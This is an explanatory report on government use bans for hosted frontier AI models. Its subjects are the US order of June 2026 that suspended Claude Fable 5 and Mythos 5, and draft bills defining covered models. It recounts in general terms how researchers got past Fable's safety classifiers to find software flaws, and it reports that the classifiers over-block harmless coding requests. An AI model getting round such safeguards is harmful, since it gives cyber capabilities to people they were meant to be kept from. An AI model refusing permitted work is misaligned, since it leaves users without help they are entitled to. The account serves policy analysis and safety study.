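# Use bans on deployed frontier AI models: definition, triggers and enforcement

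## What a use ban is and how a hosted model reaches its users

A use ban is a legal order, or a clause in a law or government contract, that forbids some or all use of an AI model already in service. It can apply to everyone or to one group, such as foreign nationals or civil servants, and to all purposes or only certain ones. Governments have most reason to consider one for a frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose models of its day. In the main real case so far, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, dates the case from 12 to 30 June 2026.

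Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. They send text to someone else's computers and get text back, and two or three companies may handle that text on the way. Each company has some of what is needed to enforce a ban (the model, the user's name, a record of what happened, a way to refuse service), but often no single company has all of it.

### Weights, inference and hosts

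A language model consists of software and a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer uses software to adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can then run the model, which is called inference. The software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and produces a word or part of a word. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The user receives the answer, while the weights stay on the computers running the model.

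A hosted model is one that a company runs on servers and offers over the internet. The host is whoever runs the inference, and may be the developer, a cloud company or a third party. Other software reaches a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests. A typical request contains the name of a model, the user's text and a credential, often a secret string called an API key. An integrator is a company whose product sends such requests. Many integrators are software-as-a-service (SaaS) firms, which rent out software over the internet. A reseller sells access to a model that someone else runs.

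One company often plays several of these roles. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the industry into seven roles, from chip maker to end user, and places Google in four of them. It attaches rules to roles rather than to whole companies, which is sensible for use bans because the same cloud company may develop one model and only host another.

### Bans on training, on release and on use

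A ban on training applies before the model's weights exist. Curl and Rozenshtein describe proposals to require licences for training runs above a set amount of computing, with cloud companies needing government approval before allowing such a run. Inspectors could look for the biggest runs because they occupy thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres, some of which are visible from satellites. They couldn't detect banned use this way, because a data centre answering questions with a banned model looks the same from the outside as one using a permitted model.

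A bar on first release comes later, when the weights exist but only the developer and perhaps some testers can run them. It would block what the European Union's AI Act calls "placing on the market", which the definition accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 9* describes as first making a system or general-purpose model available on the EU market. At this stage, an order to one company is usually enough, and no customer has yet built anything on the model.

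Once a product is in circulation, EU law has two further words. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a withdrawal is a measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Both survive in the text as amended in 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces. A use ban is closest to a recall, and Anthropic chose that word too when it objected, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to "recalling a commercial model". (The EU definitions cover AI systems, a term that the Act keeps apart from general-purpose AI models, so how well they fit a model like Claude is a legal question in itself.)

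For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall have nearly the same effect. The host computes each answer on request, so once it stops the service, users have nothing left to use. The two differ for downloaded weights, because a withdrawal ends new downloads but leaves every existing copy working.

A single statute can cover more than one stage. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Obernolte, is federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. A reader of such a bill has to check in each clause which of the two a given power covers.

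Companies also restrict use through their own acceptable use policies, which list content that users may not generate and activities they may not pursue. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* examined the policies of 30 developers in 2024. A developer makes its policy binding by writing it into the terms of service or a licence, and can respond to a violation by limiting the user's queries or closing the account. A host would use much the same tools to obey a government ban. But a developer can waive its own rules by private contract, which it cannot do with a government order. Klyman points out that a firm in a restricted industry may negotiate a more permissive contract, and that regulators and the public, who see only the published policy, may then believe the restriction still holds.

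Providers routinely take models out of service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide for business customers, lists two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as deprecated, the usual step before retirement. Under a ban, withdrawal is compulsory and may come at very short notice.

### One request, from the desk to the server

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company uses GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sells by subscription. She picks Claude Fable 5 from the menu of models and asks it to explain an old billing routine.

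When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, it left the model off by default for business customers, so an administrator at her employer, the insurance company, had to switch it on and can switch it off again for all staff. The employer doesn't hold the model's weights, but it knows who she is, and its personnel files may well record her nationality, which no one further along the chain is likely to have. For this reason, after the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers as well as developers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider controls for establishing users' nationality.

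GitHub is the integrator. It knows her account and the organisation that pays for it. Before sending her prompt on, GitHub runs it through its own filters for harmful content and, if the customer has that check on, for matches with public code. It can also remove Fable 5 from the menu for every Copilot user at once. GitHub does not run the model on its own servers. It lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Anthropic as hosts for its Claude models, but does not say which host runs which model. GitHub sends the request with its own credential, as is normal when one company's software calls another's API. This makes GitHub the host's customer, and unless it passes along some identifier, the host cannot tell this programmer from any other Copilot user, let alone know which passport she holds.

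Suppose the request goes to AWS, which offers Claude through its Amazon Bedrock service. AWS checks the credential and runs a copy of the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS owns and operates a separate account for each model developer in each region, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access. Anthropic therefore does not see the logs, prompts or answers there. It also appears unable to stop Fable 5 on Bedrock without getting AWS to act.

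AWS can refuse a request. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who wants Fable 5 must first agree that AWS may store prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its staff review them. If an account has not agreed, AWS lists the model as unavailable and returns an error to its requests. AWS applies this setting separately for each account and region, which suggests that it could carry out an order limited to certain accounts or regions as well as a total one.

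The same rules determine what evidence survives. For Fable 5, the text of her request should exist for up to a month. For Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, AWS keeps no text at all, whatever the customer's settings, and some large customers can obtain the same exemption for Fable 5. It is also unclear whom an investigator should ask. According to a July 2026 copy of GitHub's hosting page, Anthropic retains Fable 5 prompts and outputs, but AWS wrote in November that the content stays within AWS and does not go to Anthropic. The two accounts may differ because of their dates or because of the route a request takes. Either way, an investigator would probably need three records to prove that a particular foreign national used Fable 5 on a particular day: the employer's record of her nationality, GitHub's record of her account and the host's record of which model ran.

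AWS's servers produce the answer and send it back along the same path through GitHub, which filters it again before it appears in her editor. Any of the companies can cut off access. The employer can do so for its own staff, GitHub for Copilot's users, AWS for Bedrock's customers, and Anthropic for everyone whose requests end on servers that it operates.

Other routes to Claude arrange these parts differently. AWS sells a second service, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes as Anthropic's own platform with AWS supplying the login, access control and billing. Microsoft offers Claude through its model catalogue, Foundry, with two hosting options.

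| Route to Claude | Who runs the inference | Whose infrastructure | Who checks the caller's credential | Who processes prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic and AWS |
| Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft | Anthropic, on Microsoft's infrastructure |
| Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic |

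Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked on a Microsoft help forum what data Anthropic keeps when a customer reaches Claude through Foundry, and whether Anthropic's policy or its commercial terms with Microsoft apply. Anthropic partly answers this in its guide. When Claude runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, retained text stays there, including anything Anthropic's safety systems flag for review, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. Azure carries only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so requests for Fable and Mythos go to Anthropic's infrastructure. For Mythos, Anthropic also steers customers away from plain API keys, which work for anyone who has them, and towards expiring tokens from Microsoft's identity service.

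Microsoft hosts other models in its catalogue itself and processes the prompts. A use ban can therefore require different orders for two models in the same catalogue. Microsoft can stop inference on a model it hosts, but for a model that Anthropic hosts, it can only block access through its own service, and Anthropic's servers will still answer customers who reach the model another way.

### When the user holds the weights

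No such chain exists for a downloaded open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy and run. The insurance company could run it on its own machine, disconnected from the network. It would then hold the weights and be both host and user. Only the company would know who had asked what, and it could delete the logs or never make any. The developer would not know that the copy was running, and nobody outside the company could cut off its access.

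Users can also get an open-weight model through intermediaries. GitHub offers Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on US servers that GitHub and Microsoft manage, and sends no prompts to Moonshot. A ban could quite easily be enforced against that service through GitHub, but a customer who lost access could download the same weights and keep using the model, given suitable hardware.

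Licences do little to fill the gap. Some developers of open models write restrictions into their licences; the one for Falcon 180B, for example, forbade users to host the model with an API. But when Klyman wrote, nobody had legally tested whether developers could enforce the use restrictions in one common family of these licences, and few people were employed to enforce them.

### Four questions for any ban

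A use ban has to specify what it forbids, who decides, who must act and how compliance will be checked. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is one example. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to require a technical capability for shutdown. Lieu's office describes a graduated response, from slowing a system down to stopping it completely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the Department of Homeland Security could give the order when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The requirement would apply to developers that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. The bill relies on incident reports and forensic records to check compliance, and defying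 an emergency shutdown order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

A ban can also bind a model's users rather than its developer. A 2026 notice from the same department bars US civilian agencies from using products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. According to the report, the notice also covers products that other firms developed with DeepSeek's models. To comply, the agencies have to find out which models their software suppliers use.

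The four answers constrain one another. If a ban covers only foreign nationals, at least one party that must act has to know which users are foreign, and a host that sees only an integrator's credential does not know this. If only the developer must act, it can stop its own servers quickly but needs AWS's help to stop the copy in Bedrock.

Checking may be the hardest of the four. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens those who comply while others ignore it. Even which model answered a request is hard to establish from outside. A Foundry customer can choose the name of a Claude deployment, and the customer's software sends that name in its requests, so an inspector who saw only the request could not tell which weights had produced the reply.

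## The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, Fable to the general public with heavy safeguards and Mythos to a small number of partners with fewer. The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its strongest models to find and patch flaws in their own software. Mythos 5 ran without Fable's safety classifiers (AWS, 2026), which are smaller AI systems that scan each exchange and stop the main model from answering when a request appears to seek help with a cyberattack.

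Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Accounts differ on how far the government had agreed to the release, and none comes from a named official. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims explicit approval. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said only that the government knew the release date and did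 not object.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, after which the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for the Glasswing list, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, some officials wanted the controls before anyone had shown them a jailbreak.

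### From Amazon's report to the letter of 12 June

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June on a White House call about another subject, and officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

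Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, later played down Jassy's part. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny the call when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 pm it received a formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.

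Some retellings, including The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, count the 90 minutes from the letter. The starting point affects how abrupt the order looks. If the period began with the phone call, it ended at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the letter, and Anthropic let an informal warning pass. If it began with the letter, it ended shortly before 7 pm, and Anthropic overran a legal deadline by three hours. The earlier start seems more likely, since Axios gives a time and a source for it and The Decoder was summarising Axios. But the 90-minute figure comes from people close to Anthropic.

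### An order against foreigners that stopped everyone

Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a given export. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted it in a story that News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before providing Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no reason for the restriction.

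The order reached inside the United States because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before letting a Canadian engineer in its own San Francisco office use the models, just as it did for a bank in Paris. (Lawyers dispute whether answering requests over the internet is an export at all.)

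Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available.

The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, had to work out what the order meant for its citizens. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to set the order aside. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter from computer security specialists arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter had over 40 signatures by 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned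 model* (2026), and 126 by the time of SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the post point by point. Sacks drew on conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. He argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, and that if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's cyber capabilities get them. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found such a failure, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. Sacks couldn't see how a jailbreak of a "cyber weapon" could be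 anything but serious, especially to a company that had publicised the dangers of Mythos and asked for regulation.

In response to the complaint that officials had singled out one company, one official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Officials may also have had a motive that Sacks left out. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

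Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it called the technique narrow, said it had exposed a few minor flaws that were already public, and complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. On 30 June it published test results and disclosed that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail it had left out of its first statement. In the tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit code; it named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

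These results come only from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in them. The closest thing to an outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report. By her account in CyberScoop, the researchers gave Claude models open-source code with known flaws to review, Fable at first refused, and they got further only through several manual steps. She considered this ordinary defensive work. But she got the report from Anthropic and had signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

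Fable's own model card, the document Anthropic published about its testing, records that the UK's AI Security Institute achieved a substantial jailbreak and said it was making progress towards a universal one. This makes the worry about Fable's guardrails look less far-fetched than Amazon's finding does by itself. thezvi, who brings up the jailbreak, still thinks the government handled the order terribly and doubts that the institute's work prompted it.

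Anthropic and Sacks were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests measure what the jailbreak had already produced, and if they are sound, that output was no reason to treat Fable differently from GPT-5.5. Sacks was worried about what a gap in the guardrails might expose next. Tests on weaker models can't settle that, because those models have no Mythos-level abilities to expose. A more useful test would push Amazon's technique as far as it would go on Fable itself. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is relevant, but the public again has only Anthropic's word for it. On the government's side, Kessler told Congress only that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and Sacks cited the trusted partner's opinion. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about this particular jailbreak, but the broader worry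 remains unresolved.

### Exemption, withdrawal and return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. One difficulty was that officials had named several different conditions for lifting the order. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for some weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems. In other press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could train a classifier against one known technique, but no developer knows how to make a model immune to all jailbreaks. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that this was widely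 agreed. On 18 June, four House members, including Representatives Lieu and Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

The restrictions then came off in stages, and what Anthropic offered was often narrower than what the law allowed.

| From | Anthropic needed a licence to serve | Fable 5 in practice | Mythos 5 in practice |
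|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Any foreign person, for either model | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Any foreign person for Fable; for Mythos, those outside the listed organisations and Anthropic's staff | Off for all customers | Returning to the listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Nobody | Off until the next day | Listed US organisations |
| 1 July | Nobody | Back worldwide, first on Anthropic's own services | Listed US organisations, with others waiting |

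The exemption of 26 June came in a letter from Lutnick to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that it covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. (Mayer Brown places this letter one week after the order, but the dates on the two letters are two weeks apart.) Lutnick named the institutions in an annex and also exempted their foreign employees, according to the passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That removed most of the nationality problem, since Anthropic only had to know which organisation a request came from. Foreign staff at these institutions could now use Mythos, while Fable stayed off for everybody even though it had more safeguards. The likely reason is that the government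 could vet a list of institutions but not the members of the public who used Fable.

Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Allied governments and companies still had to wait, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither model required a licence any more, so S&P Global's later description of a partial reversal fits the 26 June exemption better than the final outcome. Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach users the controls were meant to exclude. He did not say which change had reduced that risk.

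Fable returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own services, such as the Claude.ai website and the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on AWS's Amazon Bedrock in a test also dated 1 July. The order had lasted 18 days, and customers had been without Fable for slightly longer.

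Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its remaining Glasswing partners, at home or abroad, but an informal understanding with the government had replaced the legal ban. The company said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to those partners.

### The new classifier and Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had responded to the jailbreak by working closely with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user sees a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

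The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department acted against Fable.

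At launch, Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. The new classifier blocks harmless requests even more often, particularly in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish a rate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable's performance had got worse. The new classifier may explain some of this, since blocked requests go to a weaker model.

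Anthropic also made a set of commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for tests.
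- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry, and with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

A 2 June executive order had already proposed a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported.

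## Defining the banned model and the banned conduct

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June named its targets, which was enough for one order to one company about two products already on sale. A legislature writing a general power to order such bans can't name most of the models the law will cover, because they don't exist yet. It has to define them by a property they will share. It also has to decide which activities involving a model an order may stop.

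Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 make these choices differently, and neither is law. The AI Kill Switch bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The US House had sent the FRONTIER bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's sponsors are revising it but had not released a new text by 29 November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress begins on 3 January.

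### Names, thresholds and capability tests

The easiest way to identify a model is by name. Nobody has to measure anything, and the company knows immediately which service to stop. But a name covers only a model that somebody has already singled out, and a company can sell the same weights under a different name.

The FRONTIER bill instead uses a computing power threshold, covering general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

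The AI Kill Switch bill turns computing into money. It covers AI systems whose development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price, which the Secretary of Homeland Security determines. That figure is only a starting point, because the Secretary must update the definition within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking account of what the systems can do and how developers make their weights available. The FRONTIER bill leaves officials less room. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme may raise the 10^26 line but not lower it. (Even that power refers to a "subsection (l)" of the definitions, which have numbered paragraphs and no such subsection.)

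A capability test would define the banned model by what it can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. This definition most closely matches the reason for a ban, but somebody has to run the test and defend the result.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues against using a count of training operations to decide which models a rule covers. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did better than earlier models in mathematics and coding because it used more computing on each answer. A count of training operations leaves out that computing. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's tests in June, if sound, also support the argument, because even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the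 exploit code that Fable had written.

Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that engineers repeat from a saved checkpoint. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing used to run it might count as training. A developer near the threshold could choose the counting method that keeps its model below it.

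They would place legal duties on large developers, identified by their spending on research or computing, and focus less on particular models. Both bills partly do this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER bill places its heavier reporting and audit duties on companies above certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The power to order a suspension, however, applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, regardless of revenue or AI spending.

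The Kill Switch bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and this wording could defeat the bill's purpose. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading the Secretary could not have ordered Anthropic to stop it in June. Officials could reply that the "technology" is the whole Claude line, but the bill doesn't specify that. Unless the yearly update fixes this, the Secretary would be unable to stop a new model in its first months, when the least is known about it.

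Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a statute can refer directly to dangerous properties, because they think those properties are still too uncertain. They think regulation is most useful for gathering evidence before anyone is sure what to look for. This is a good argument about reporting duties but a weaker one against a use ban, because a government orders a ban when it thinks it already has evidence about a particular model.

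A different difficulty with a capability test for a ban is choosing the baseline to compare the model against. Anthropic argued in June that Fable had done nothing other models couldn't do. The FRONTIER bill disregards the risk from information that people can get elsewhere, unless that other source is also a foundation model. Anthropic therefore couldn't claim this exclusion by showing that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws. The rule stops developers from using one dangerous model to excuse the next, but it also lets the government single out one of several equally capable products, which is what Anthropic's supporters complained about.

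The FRONTIER bill combines three of these methods. The Commerce Secretary may act only against models above a compute threshold, must find an imminent catastrophic risk, and must identify the model in the order. The threshold therefore limits the government's power rather than defining what is banned, and this changes which mistakes do the most harm. When a threshold triggers paperwork, setting it too low burdens harmless developers. When it only makes an order possible, a harmless developer loses little by being above it, but the Secretary cannot act against a dangerous small model below it. So a power to raise the threshold but not lower it seems backwards for bans, though it does protect small developers from a hostile administration.

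### What 10^26 operations cost

The two thresholds look like different ways of writing the same number, and at some prices they are. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real training runs achieve only part of this because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. The whole run then takes

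10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about 96 days on 30,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to about $139 million. Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, so the $2 is an illustration and not a market average.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
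| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The Kill Switch bill's cost test catches smaller models than the FRONTIER bill does when chips rent for more than $1.44 an hour, and only larger ones when they rent for less. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in operations covers more developers, including some nowhere near the frontier, while a threshold set in dollars corresponds to more operations and so rises with the size of the largest training runs. Newer chips have the same effect even if the hourly rent doesn't change, because they perform more operations per hour. California's legislators faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Critics said its threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover ordinary models, and according to Ball and Ramakrishnan,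 an amendment added a second condition of $100 million in computing costs. The bill covered a model only if it met both conditions, so the narrower one always determined coverage.

Numerical precision also affects the cost of training. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the FRONTIER bill counts 8-bit operations the same as any others. If a developer did all its training at 8 bits with the same utilisation, 10^26 operations would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million at $2 an hour. The FRONTIER bill would cover that model, but the Kill Switch bill would not.

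The cost test also does not specify which day's price applies. The Kill Switch bill refers to what the computing "would" cost at the prevailing price. If that means the price when the question arises, a model that cost $139 million to train would no longer be covered once the hourly price of computing halved, even though its weights and abilities had not changed. A drafter could prevent this by specifying the price on the day training ended.

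### Renamed, altered and copied models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so whether a ban on one also covers the other depends on how the ban defines "model".

If a ban defines a model by its weights, Fable 5 and Mythos are the same model. The FRONTIER bill seems to take this view, since it defines a model by its training, so an order against "Fable 5" would arguably stop Mythos as well. That could be excessive, because the risk of the public getting past Fable's guardrails is not an obvious reason to cut off a vetted partner who never had those guardrails. But if a ban defines the model as the product, a company could get around an order against Fable by selling the same weights with weaker filters and a new name.

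The Kill Switch bill's definition is closer to the product than to the underlying model. It covers AI "systems", which include software and other tools that operate autonomously using AI, so Fable with its classifiers and Mythos without them could count as two systems. The revenue test would then apply to each separately. Mythos, which has few partners, might fall below the $500 million threshold while Fable exceeded it, and the bill would then not cover Mythos, the more dangerous product.

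A better solution is to ban the weights and state the conditions for running them. The FRONTIER bill permits this because an order may depend on whether specified facts are present, including particular safeguards. In June, officials could have prohibited serving these weights to the public without a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, and Fable could have come back when Anthropic switched one on. They would still have had to agree on how well the classifier must work, but the order would have specified how the ban could end.

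An order that identifies a model by its weights needs no special rule for renaming. A regulator could keep a cryptographic hash of the weights file, which is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. A different hash is weak evidence of a different model, because changing a single weight changes the hash without affecting the model's abilities.

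Under the FRONTIER bill, an order against a model also covers any model produced by modifying its weights, unless the order says otherwise. The bill's examples include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material, quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning, which removes some of the weights. A model made by merging the weights with those of another model is also covered. This seems right for a ban, since anyone who wanted to keep a banned model in use would find these methods easy.

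Distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the first model's answers without giving it the weights, is a harder case. The bill extends an order to any model developed afterwards whose training relied "in substantial part" on the banned model's outputs, weights or internal workings. This includes distilled models, even those far too small to reach 10^26 operations. Which companies would have to obey depends separately on whom the order binds.

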